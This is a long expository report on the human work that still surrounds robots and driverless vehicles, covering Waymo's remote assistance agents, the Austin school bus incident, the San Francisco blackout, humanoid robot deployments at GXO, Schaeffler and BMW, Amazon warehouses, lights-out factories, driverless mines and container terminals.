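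Brooks concludes that humanoid robots will not become dexterous by watching people, which is how Figure and Tesla, two companies building them, have said they are training theirs. A video shows where the fingers went but not what they felt. Teleoperation isn't much better, since the operator feels little of what the robot touches. Brooks points out that machine learning succeeded with speech and images after engineers had spent decades learning to record and transmit them so that people could make sense of them later. Nobody has done this for touch. Brooks also doubts that engineers are teaching robots the right thing. Their robots typically turn each moment's sensor readings into a movement, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

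For these reasons, Brooks thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Brooks discloses in the essay that his own company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

The match videos also support the other side of the argument, because the woman did light the match with numb fingertips. People who have lost an arm still farm, weld and work on building sites using a split hook, which has two rigid fingers moved by a cable and gives almost no sense of touch. People can do most everyday jobs in mittens, though slowly and clumsily. A machine doesn't need to grip a welding torch, because an engineer can bolt the torch to the machine's arm.

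Some of the evidence since Brooks wrote favours this reply. His essay endorsed a list by the roboticist Benjie Holson of 15 challenges that an eight-year-old could do, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within a few months, Physical Intelligence showed robots doing most of them with cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since published a harder list, which robots have not completed. π0.7 also has a separate layer that chooses the next step of a job, so it follows a plan of sorts, although touch plays little part in adjusting that plan.

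The two sides are partly answering different questions. Brooks disputes the claim that a humanoid could do any manual job without changes to the workplace. The reply is that machines with cruder hands would still do most work, in workplaces designed around them. That seems right for factories, but the argument relies heavily on human intelligence, because the person wearing the hook knows what a stuck bolt is and what to try next.

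Cameras can replace touch only where the work is visible. A technician who reaches behind a flange to push in a connector, or turns a screw at the back of a cabinet, works almost entirely by feel. A camera on a robot's wrist reaching behind the flange would mostly show the flange. Factories have solved narrow versions of this problem, for example with automatic screwdrivers that detect a crossed thread from the resistance to turning. But each of these machines does one job, usually after a person has placed the parts in front of it.

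### Cables and other floppy things

A robot that knows a rigid part's position and angle can predict where every point on it will be. But a cable can bend anywhere along its length, and pulling one end may move the rest in ways that are hard to predict.

The standard example is assembling a wire harness, the branching bundle of cables that connects the electrical parts of a car or machine. Machines can cut the wires, strip them, crimp on the terminals, splice them and wrap the bundle in tape. But no machine can lay out a whole harness, and laboratory robots are only starting to guide single wires into clamps. Cost also keeps people in the job. Harnesses come in so many versions that a machine built for one may be useless for the next, and manual labour has so far been cheaper than fixed automation.

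Robots can fold a shirt but not lay a cable, though both are floppy. Holson's explanation of why laundry suits robots, which Brooks quotes, suggests a reason. Folding needs only a little force and a hand that opens and closes, the camera can see whether the grip is good, and an error of one to three centimetres is harmless. With a cable, an error of one centimetre would leave the connector out of its socket. *BEE* makes a similar point about precise work in general, in which an error of a few millimetres can undo everything the robot has done up to then.

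Harness work also looks suited to the methods that worked for laundry. The cables come to the same bench every day, the worker can usually see them, and each shift could supply hundreds of demonstrations. Better predictions of how soft things move would help too, and video models are improving at making them. Among the tasks machines still struggle with, harness work seems the most likely to be automated soon.

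### Repairs in old equipment

Repair combines most of these difficulties. Breakdowns depart from routine, so a technician must first work out what has gone wrong and how to reach it. A pump installed 30 years ago may now have a pipe in front of it. The technician may have to squeeze in sideways, find a bolt by touch and push hard on a spanner. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing free, and a robot would also need something to clamp itself to.

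Learning from demonstrations is least suited to this kind of work. Nguyen's best models needed 100 recordings of one task, made with the same robot in the same place. A technician may never see the same fault in the same position a hundred times, so a robot would have to combine skills from other jobs on the spot, which is what robots did worst at in the trials.

Owners can avoid some manual repair work by changing the equipment. Airlines and data centres already swap a failed unit for a spare and repair the old one on a bench, with good light and plenty of room. Designers of new plants could go further by using modules that line up on pins and connectors that a simple gripper can push into place. This does little for machinery already installed. Some of that will be cheaper to scrap than to adapt, and people will have to repair the rest by hand for as long as it stays in use.

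## What do people still do for driverless vehicles?

Driving in city traffic is one of the few hard physical tasks that machines now do commercially with nobody on board to help. Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. People still respond to requests for help from its cars, talk to passengers, clean and charge the vehicles, and fetch the ones that get stuck.

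Much of the public information about the remote part of this work comes from the seven companies' replies to Senator Markey in early 2026. Markey's office published the replies in a single file, which begins with the one from Aurora, a company that runs driverless trucks (Interiano, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026).

### One request at Waymo

The car's software sends a request to a human agent when it meets something ambiguous, such as an odd obstruction or a traffic light that is out. It may do so even when it could confidently continue. Nobody is watching the car before the request. The system looks for an available agent in Arizona, Michigan or one of two cities in the Philippines who has passed the test for that type of question.

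The agent's tools depend on the question. For the simplest requests, the agent checks whether the cabin is empty or clean. For others, the agent answers yes-or-no questions about the road or, in more complex cases, suggests a path around an obstacle. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see the car's planned movement.

Waymo's agents can't steer or brake the cars. They send back advice, which the software compares with what the sensors show at that moment. In a video cited in Waymo's letter, an agent suggested a path and the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter that path. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an American centre, and about 250 to or from the Philippines. The whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds". Waymo says that in the vast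 majority of cases, the software settles the question before an agent replies.

If a car's request goes unanswered, its next move depends on why it sent the request. If the connection drops, the car can drive on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. But Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that its software sometimes kept a car where it was at a dark traffic light until an agent replied. In those cases, a human was in the loop in the strict sense.

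Agents see a car only when it requests help, so they avoid the tedium that makes safety drivers inattentive. But this also leaves nobody in a position to catch mistakes the software doesn't detect. If it misreads a sign with complete confidence, for example, the car won't send a request.

After a crash, a more senior team based in the United States takes over. It talks to the police and the rider, collects data for regulators and arranges towing. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, the car braked and stopped without human help. An agent in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

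### When remote staff may drive

Tesla gives its remote staff more control. They can change a car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, unlock its doors and restart its systems. If everything else fails, they can drive it. Tesla's letter says they may take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. This is meant to let them move a badly placed car without waiting for a Tesla employee or a firefighter to reach it.

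Waymo has built a similar but much narrower feature. It lets an agent prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at a fixed angle. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

Each design has a drawback. A car that staff can only advise stays put until someone arrives if it can't act on any of the advice. Letting staff drive remotely might also let a careless operator or an intruder on the network control the car. Aurora gives this risk as a reason for building trucks that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate from a distance.

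Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts in Texas and Pittsburgh, and some used to drive commercial vehicles. A truck might send them a request when it reaches an unusual road closure. Interiano says that if no reply comes, for whatever reason, the truck should still be safe, because it would carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

The claim that a vehicle "operates safely" without its remote staff is weaker than it may sound, because a truck parked on an exit ramp is safe but its load is late. The result of the removal test depends on how often the truck would end up there without remote staff, and Aurora says only that the frequency "varies".

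### What seven companies told a senator

The other six companies didn't disclose that frequency either. Waymo called the data a trade secret and added that a raw count of requests was "not material" to how well the software performs, since most requests need no answer. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that figures from different companies can't be compared and could mislead.

They have a point about raw counts, but that is a reason to publish more figures. The most useful figure would be the number of requests per thousand miles that kept a car stopped until someone answered.

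Motional, another robotaxi company, reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with only 6% by early 2026. The total number of interactions is unknown, so these shares show that the cars got better at handling such obstacles relative to other problems, but not how much help they need overall.

Markey also asked how long messages take to travel between vehicle and operator. The replies, together with later correspondence that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected, varied widely:

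| Company | Reported one-way delay | Can remote staff drive? |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds; 500 at worst | No |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres; 250 from the Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Nuro | 200 | No |
| Motional | 300 from car to operator; 80 in return | No |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | No |
| Aurora | Not given | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |

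Markey's report treats these differences as a safety problem and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The delay matters less than this research implies for most of the companies in the table, because another tenth of a second changes little when a car is standing still and the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene.

The delay matters more when a person is driving remotely. At 10 mph, a car covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, enough to reach a pedestrian who wasn't in the last picture. Tesla is the only company in the group whose staff may drive at that speed, and it gave no figure for its delay.

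In a letter on 31 March, Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, to investigate. Markey acknowledged that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The best-documented failure of that backup happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and wait when a school bus does this. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

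A Waymo's software sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. A driver behind did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash. The source is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which doesn't explain the agent's answer.

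All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but according to his report, the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance makes most sense for suggested paths, because the software can compare a path with its sensor data, as it did with the cyclist. In Austin, the software apparently needed a person to interpret what its sensors showed, so it would have had little to check the answer against.

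It seems unlikely that the agent made the mistake because they lacked a US driving licence or were looking at an outdated picture, two possibilities also raised in the report. Waymo's agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The bus was standing still with its arms out, so a picture half a second old would have shown the same thing. The agent misread the scene despite having the authority to keep the car where it was and, because the car was already stationary, enough time.

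Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars, and Atlanta's schools documented another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall covering a software update that it said had reached every affected car by mid-November. Most of the incidents NHTSA has counted came after that. On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 cars.

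The NTSB has added another case, from 25 March, to its own investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). It isn't clear how many of these incidents involved a remote agent. If most didn't, better training for agents would leave most of the problem unsolved.

### How much work is there for 70 agents?

Waymo's February figures, which gave 43 cars for each of the 70 agents on duty, also imply roughly 1.8 minutes of on-duty agent time per ride. Seventy agents around the clock make 70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours a week, spread over 400,000 rides.

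The 1.8-minute figure measures staffing, not how much help a typical ride needs. It includes the time agents spend waiting for work, the team that deals with crashes, and checks on cars without passengers.

The staffing figure of 1.8 minutes is compatible with a wide range of intervention rates. If every ride produced one request that took an agent ten seconds, the 70 agents would be busy 9% of the time. They would be busy 47% of the time with five such requests per ride, and about 1% of the time with one request every ten rides.

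If each person works 40 hours a week, Waymo needs at least 294 people to keep 70 on duty around the clock, or about one for every ten cars.

By October 2026 the fleet had grown to 4,000 cars, and Waymo planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per car because software improvements have reduced requests per mile. If Waymo still had only 70 agents on duty, each would be responsible for about 286 cars.

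Whether that would be enough depends on how many agents are busy at once. On average:

busy agents = cars on the road × requests per car-hour × hours per request

By Little's law, the average number of busy agents equals the rate of requests multiplied by the average time each takes. If 800 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds (1/120 of an hour), then about seven agents are busy on average (800 × 1 × 1/120), and a staff of 70 looks much larger than necessary.

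Now suppose that something makes every car send a request every five minutes, or 12 an hour. Handling them all would take 80 agents. Seventy agents can answer 8,400 requests an hour, but 9,600 are coming in, so the backlog grows by 1,200 an hour. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes more than four minutes to reach the front. Although the staff is only an eighth smaller than needed, the queue keeps growing until the requests slow down or more agents log on.

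These request rates are invented, since Waymo doesn't publish real ones. But something like this happened in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes also requested confirmation from a human agent that it was safe to go. Waymo introduced these confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, when its fleet was smaller, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

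The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and Waymo's cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal and agents fell behind. Some cars sat at dark junctions waiting for an answer, which made bad traffic worse. Waymo stopped offering rides at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or sending them back to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events" that lasted two minutes or more. The regulator defines a stoppage event as a stop in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that not all of these were at dark lights, and that ordinary congestion could account for some. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, though Waymo doesn't separate the crossings that an agent confirmed from those the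 software made alone.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a failure of the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). The load formula supports that view. The blackout gave hundreds of cars the same problem within a few hours, so their requests arrived close together. A ratio of 43 cars to each agent indicates how well the service copes on ordinary days, when requests are more spread out.

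The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait to reach Waymo by phone. They made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, and apparently spent most of that time on hold. One call took 53 minutes. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which reports these figures, also describes a disabled Waymo that blocked an ambulance on its way to a call. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on the same hotline without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

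Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so they send fewer requests. This removes most of the human help with dark signals, which had been a precaution. It would be less useful in an earthquake or a flood, when the streets themselves may be unfamiliar and the cars might be unable to proceed without human help.

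How the cars behave while they wait for an agent matters as much as the number of agents. In *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Wong describes a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, when robotaxis from the Chinese company Pony.ai pulled over. An operator who uses the pseudonym Yu Fei spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and phoning the passengers inside. This surge also hit many cars at once, but a car at the roadside can wait an hour for attention without blocking an ambulance.

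### Fetching, cleaning and charging

More than 96% of the San Francisco stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The city calculates that as many as 64 ended with a person coming to move the car. Waymo knew of two cases that day in which police or firefighters moved the car. The city found at least four and suspects many more went unrecorded because its staff had more urgent things to do.

Firefighters who find a robotaxi in their way first try hand signals. If that doesn't work, they talk to the company through a speaker on the outside of the car. If remote staff can't move it, the company can release the controls so a firefighter can drive it away. Each step takes someone away from the emergency. Firefighters sent to the burning substation had to move a Waymo before other crews could get through.

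Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law school centre. The cars may have to move in a particular order, which is hard to arrange if remote staff deal with each one separately.

At a city hearing the following March, the head of San Francisco's emergency department complained that its responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove disabled vehicles, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. One idea at the hearing was to pay delivery workers from companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars.

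People do the routine physical work at depots. In its letter to Markey, Waymo lists mechanics, electricians who build and maintain the chargers, "service specialists" who get cars ready for passengers, security guards and facilities managers. It says these local jobs far outnumber its remote agents but gives no total. Aurora has helped set up an apprenticeship in Dallas that teaches vehicle repair, advanced diagnostics and sensor calibration.

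Removing the depots might matter more than removing the agents. Without agents, some cars would be stranded while others kept driving, but an electric fleet without depots would probably stop within a day or so, when its batteries ran down, however good the software was. During the blackout, Waymo began calling cars back at about 3 p.m., two hours before the surge in requests, because its own facilities had lost power.

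The software improvements that reduce remote requests also do little to reduce depot work. Once one car learns to get around a parked street-sweeper, an update can pass the skill to all the others, but depot workers still have to wipe up every drink spilled on a back seat.

### Operator ratios in China

Most of the public rules on how many people a driverless fleet needs come from China. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis, limit the taxis to designated areas, and require the city government's approval. Buses must have a driver or safety officer on board, and in principle trucks must too. Safety officers must be able to take control of the vehicle in an emergency, which Waymo's agents cannot do.

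Having one person for every three cars is probably wasteful on a normal day, compared with Waymo's 43 cars per agent, but the load formula shows that the extra people shorten waits when many cars need help at once. If every car in a fleet sent a request at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait a minute and a half for its answer with three cars per person, and more than 21 minutes with 43.

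Actual ratios of vehicles to remote workers are hard to compare. Goldman Sachs, according to Wong, estimates that there are now six vehicles for each remote worker and could be 26 by 2035. If the bank is counting everyone employed, the comparable figure for Waymo is ten cars per worker rather than 43, and most of the gap with the bank's current estimate disappears.

The work has changed as the cars have improved. Sun Jian (also a pseudonym), a former safety driver Wong interviewed, remembers taking over five or six times a day in 2021. Pony.ai's cars used to stop behind a parked vehicle and wait for guidance, and now they usually drive around it. Remote staff now spend more of their time on passengers, reminding them to fasten seat belts or reassuring someone frightened by a U-turn. One passenger in Guangzhou wanted to get out closer to a shopping mall because it was raining. Better driving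 software wouldn't eliminate such requests, though a chatbot might handle many of them.

In May 2026, Shenzhen revised its regulations to open the whole city to driverless taxis from 1 July, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026). But at about the same time, China's national authorities were reviewing the industry's safety after an outage at Apollo Go, the search company Baidu's robotaxi service, in which one failure again affected many cars (Rakhrai, 2026, *China’s self-driving safety review leaves Pony.ai unaffected*).

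Chinese robotaxi companies kept adding cars despite a regulatory pause. Caixin Global's *China robotaxi firms expand fleets despite regulatory pause* (2026) puts Pony.ai's fleet at more than 1,700 and competitor WeRide's at about 1,000 within China. From July 2027, a mandatory national standard will require self-driving systems to be as safe as human drivers and to have an override that switches them off, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The standard will apply both to cars with a human backup and to robotaxis.

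## What do people still do in warehouses, factories, mines and ports?

Unlike robotaxis, which share public streets, most other working robots are on private sites, where the owner can fence them off, put codes on the floor to guide them and keep strangers out. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, up 9% in a year (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). China installed 354,000 that year, or 59% of installations worldwide (Xinhua, *China remains world's largest industrial robot market*, 2026).

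People still far outnumber robots in factories. The world average is 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, according to IFR (2026). Most of these robots are fixed arms. Humanoids, which have arms and usually legs, are meant to take over jobs designed for people with little change to the workplace, but very few do regular work so far.

### Digit at GXO and Schaeffler

At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, a two-legged robot called Digit lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. Its maker, the American company Agility, also supplies the software that coordinates the handover. GXO began a pilot in late 2023 and signed a commercial contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). GXO plans to use Digit at two more sites from early 2027.

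Agility Robotics announced in *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* that its robot Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at Flowery Branch. In a trade-show demonstration described in Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025), Digit moved 66 totes an hour. At that pace, a single robot could move 100,000 in only about 190 eight-hour days.

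Digit's other well-documented job is at a South Carolina factory owned by Schaeffler, a German maker of car parts. It carries 25-pound baskets of new parts from a stamping press to a conveyor belt, which takes about a minute. It works two four-hour shifts a day and recharges in between. The person who used to carry the baskets now has a supervisory job, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

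Before Digit can start, Agility's engineers map the area and set up the task on site, specifying what to pick up, where to find it and where to put it down. Agility also maintains the robots it rents out. Some of the people who keep Digit running therefore work for Agility and would not be on Schaeffler's payroll.

The Schaeffler robots can't detect people nearby, so they work behind a plexiglass barrier. This protects employees but makes it awkward to help the robot. Anyone picking up a dropped basket presumably has to stop the robot until they finish. Agility's next model, Digit 5, is supposed to detect people and respond by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down.

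### What 98% leaves for people to do

Digit moved about 25,000 totes at Schaeffler facilities with roughly 98% "operational accuracy". Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, quotes the figure from an Agility filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission but does not define the term.

The 98% figure probably means the share of totes that Digit moved correctly, which would be 20 exceptions per 1,000 totes, or about 500 in all. If the walk back to the press also takes a minute, Digit carries 30 baskets an hour and makes a mistake about every 100 minutes, or nearly five times in a day's two four-hour shifts. If mistakes are independent, Digit has about a 9% chance (0.98^120) of completing a shift of 120 baskets without one.

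But the figure might instead measure the share of scheduled time that the robot was working. Two per cent of an eight-hour day is just under ten minutes, which could be one long jam or ten short ones. Agility's own staff have mixed the two measures. Automation World reports that the company's product chief read from a screen at the trade show that Digit had a "cycle success rate between 98% and 100% availability".

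Neither reading shows how often a person had to help. A robot that drops a basket might pick it up itself. If Digit could recover from three of every four mistakes, people would deal with only five per 1,000 totes. But if each mistake blocked the conveyor, somebody would have to stay nearby all day.

Agility also reports 65,000 hours of operation across nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). At 30 totes an hour, the totes counted at GXO and Schaeffler would account for about 4,200 of those hours. The other sites must account for part of the difference, and the tote counts may be older than the count of hours. Waiting, testing and slower work could explain the rest, so an hour of robot operation is a poor substitute for an hour of human work.

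### When a robot costs less than a person

The entry-level wage at the Schaeffler factory is $20 an hour, and Agility says each of its Digit robots costs $10 to $25 an hour. At those prices, an employer could reasonably choose either a worker or a robot.

The choice between a robot and a worker depends heavily on how long the robot works each day. Agility plans to rent out Digit 5 for about $8,500 a month, or $102,000 a year, including software and maintenance. That comes to about $35 an hour if the robot works eight hours a day all year, and about $14 if it works 20. Agility hopes a battery that recharges in nine minutes will allow more than 20 productive hours a day. A better battery could therefore lead companies to replace people even if the robot's hands and software stayed the same. The comparison assumes that the customer has 20 hours of baskets to carry each day and doesn't have to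 pay someone to stand by.

Few customers have reached that point. Crowe reports that Agility's sales in 2025 were $1.8 million, enough to rent about 18 robots for a year at the Digit 5 price. Some customers are paying to experiment, and Sellers says a trial costs about $500,000.

### Eleven months at BMW

Figure 02 robots from the American company Figure AI worked at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for 11 months. According to Sellers, they handled over 90,000 pieces of sheet metal and helped build more than 30,000 cars. They filled a gap between the factory's existing machines by taking parts from racks and placing them on a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them.

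According to Figure's own account, published in November 2025, the robot's targets were to place three parts within 84 seconds, place at least 99% of parts correctly, and finish each shift without human intervention. At that speed, it would place nearly 1,300 parts in a ten-hour shift. A success rate of exactly 99% would still mean about 13 mistakes, so the robot could only avoid human intervention if it corrected its own mistakes or did considerably better than 99%.

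People also had to repair the robots. The forearm, which has motors and moving cables packed into a small space, failed most often. Figure retired the robots at the end of the project and used what it had learned to design the next model. The 11 months are good evidence that a humanoid can do one real factory job, but they also included a lot of engineering work that an ordinary customer would not want to pay for.

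BMW calls humanoids a supplement to its existing automation and is testing another model, Hexagon Robotics' AEON, in Leipzig. It was field-testing humanoids at Spartanburg again by August 2026, according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026), though experts doubted they would bring the promised efficiency gains.

### How many humanoids have a job?

Robot makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to the market research firm IDC. Sellers reports that about 30% went into real-world work, up from about 16% in 2025.

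The 30% is what remains after subtracting three other uses. According to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026), research and education, performances and exhibitions, and government centres that collect training data together received 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% in 2025. The remaining 31%, about 7,700 robots, covers shops and tourism as well as factories and warehouses. *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (IT之家, 2026) also notes that small, cheap humanoids have started to reach homes as companions and children's teachers.

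TechNode (2026) gives a higher share, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70% of about 19,100 first-half shipments. The two estimates probably differ because TechNode's "commercial" category includes robots that companies rent out to dance at shopping centres, which IDC counts as performances. IDC's narrower figure is more useful here, but it is still best read as an upper limit on how many of the new robots do ordinary work.

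The number of humanoid robots that replace a worker's daily labour could be far smaller than the number shipped, because shipments include robots that are still in their crates or in trials. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* reports that a McKinsey consultant told the Wall Street Journal that around 200 humanoids were working in factories.

Companies plan to use many more humanoids. Schaeffler wants hundreds by 2030. GXO has agreed with Apptronik, another American robot maker, to aim for up to 1,000 over four years if trials of picking, packing and moving goods succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). But the research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to be using humanoids in production in factories and supply chains by 2028. IFR likewise does not expect factories to adopt them widely as general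 helpers in the near or medium term.

Trade rules may slow the spread of mobile robots, including humanoids, in the United States. In July 2026, American regulators stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots, though previously approved models can still be sold. If the restriction lasts, US humanoid sales in 2027 could be 41% lower than without it, according to IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026). American makers depend on China for motors, batteries and other parts, and IDC does not expect them to reach mass production until the end of 2028.

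### Amazon's pickers, packers and technicians

At Amazon, people still take most items off the shelves, put new stock on them and pack many of the orders. After packing, robot arms sort the parcels and mobile robots take carts of them to the loading docks. Robots have taken over more of the work after packing than before it because a sealed parcel is much easier for a machine to handle than the mixed objects that go into it.

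The most detailed public evidence on staffing comes from internal Amazon documents that the New York Times described in October 2025. According to the documents, a warehouse with about a thousand robots in Shreveport, Louisiana, needed a quarter fewer workers in the previous year than it would have without the new automation. Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. The company replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the views of one team.

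The documents compare Shreveport with a hypothetical version of the same warehouse without the robots, because the building was new and nobody lost a job there when they arrived. A plan for an existing warehouse at Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, is easier to interpret. It had about 4,000 workers, and Amazon expected it to handle 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer people after a refit, which would raise output per worker by up to 57%. Amazon could cut those jobs by not replacing people who leave, so there would be no layoffs to report.

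Shreveport also had more than 160 robotics technicians, who look after equipment that older warehouses don't have. They earned at least $24.45 an hour, while most other workers started at $19.50. But a worker who loses a picking job does not automatically get a technician's job, and one technician can look after machines that do the work of several pickers. The plan for Stone Mountain makes sense only if there are fewer new maintenance jobs than lost jobs.

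Amazon's warehouses are still far from passing the removal test. If everyone left, the mobile robots could keep carrying shelves to picking stations, but most stations would have nobody to take items off the shelves. Robots such as Vulcan Pick could fill some orders until a serious jam stopped them.

### Factories with the lights off

A "lights-out" factory can run with nobody on the production floor. The best-known belongs to Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker with a complex near Mount Fuji. According to a 2003 article in the magazine *Business 2.0*, robots there were building about 50 other robots every 24 hours and could run unsupervised for as long as 30 days.

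Unlike most claims about unattended factories, this one gives a length of time. People still had to design the parts, bring in materials, repair the machines and take away the finished robots, but the length of time shows that they could do this work in occasional visits.

The *Business 2.0* article doesn't count the people who made those visits possible. Staffing is better documented at a Philips factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, which John Markoff of the New York Times visited in 2012. There, 128 robot arms assembled electric shavers in three shifts a day, every day of the year. One arm bent pairs of fine connector wires and slipped them into tiny holes. Robots generally struggle with loose wires, but the wires here were always the same and in the same place.

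The Philips factory still had several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in Zhuhai, China, where people did the assembly by hand. The robot arms moved so fast that Philips enclosed them in glass cages to protect the people supervising them.

Even after the 90% reduction, people still supervised every shift, while robots did the repetitive assembly. Philips could justify building equipment for each wire and screw because it had chosen a product it could make in huge numbers. Such equipment is much harder to justify for products that come in many versions, like wire harnesses.

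### Driverless mines

The mining company Rio Tinto began testing driverless haul trucks in 2008 in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region in north-western Australia. The trucks carry ore and waste rock from the diggers to a crusher or dump. Staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, supervise them along with other parts of the operation.

Mines suit driverless trucks because the owner controls every road, knows which vehicles are on the site and can fit them all with equipment that reports their position. Software assigns each truck a route on a digital map, and the truck stops if its sensors detect something unexpected in its path.

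People still operate most of the diggers that load the trucks. Others drive the graders and bulldozers that maintain the roads, and the water carts that keep the dust down. If a truck stops because of a rock in the road, someone has to go and look at it, and perhaps clear it, before work can continue. The site also needs mechanics, electricians and tyre fitters.

Driving is the job that disappeared. A truck that runs around the clock needs four drivers, each working an average of 42 hours a week, so a fleet of 50 would employ 200 drivers. If one controller could supervise 25 trucks, an invented but cautious ratio, the fleet would need two controllers at a time and eight in all. Moving the work to a control room would preserve only a small share of the jobs.

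Rio Tinto reported that in 2017 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than an ordinary one, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. The driverless trucks work longer partly because they don't stop for breaks or shift changes. The extra hours also create more work for mechanics, since engines and tyres wear out with use.

Rio Tinto's ore trains changed in a similar way in 2018 and now run to the coast without drivers, under supervision from Perth. The company used to have to take drivers long distances across the desert by road to change shifts, and much of that travel is no longer needed.

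Timothy B. Lee describes a Chilean mine where the last 1% of the work still needs someone on site. This seems less of a problem for an owner with a large fleet. Each truck would need only a little of that person's time, but the stoppages of a hundred trucks might fill a whole shift.

### Automated container terminals

At a container terminal, large cranes on the quay lift containers on and off ships. Vehicles take the containers to a storage yard, where other cranes stack them until a lorry, train or another ship collects them. In 1993, Rotterdam had driverless vehicles carrying containers between the quay and the yard. Many terminals have since automated their yard cranes, and at some of them the people who control the quay cranes now work in an office instead of a cabin high above the ship.

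Securing the containers is still largely manual. Workers fit or remove twistlocks, metal fasteners that join the corners of stacked containers. On deck, they also brace the lower part of a stack with long steel rods that they tighten by hand. They do this in narrow gaps, in any weather, on ships that differ in layout. Other workers plug in refrigerated containers and check that they stay cold.

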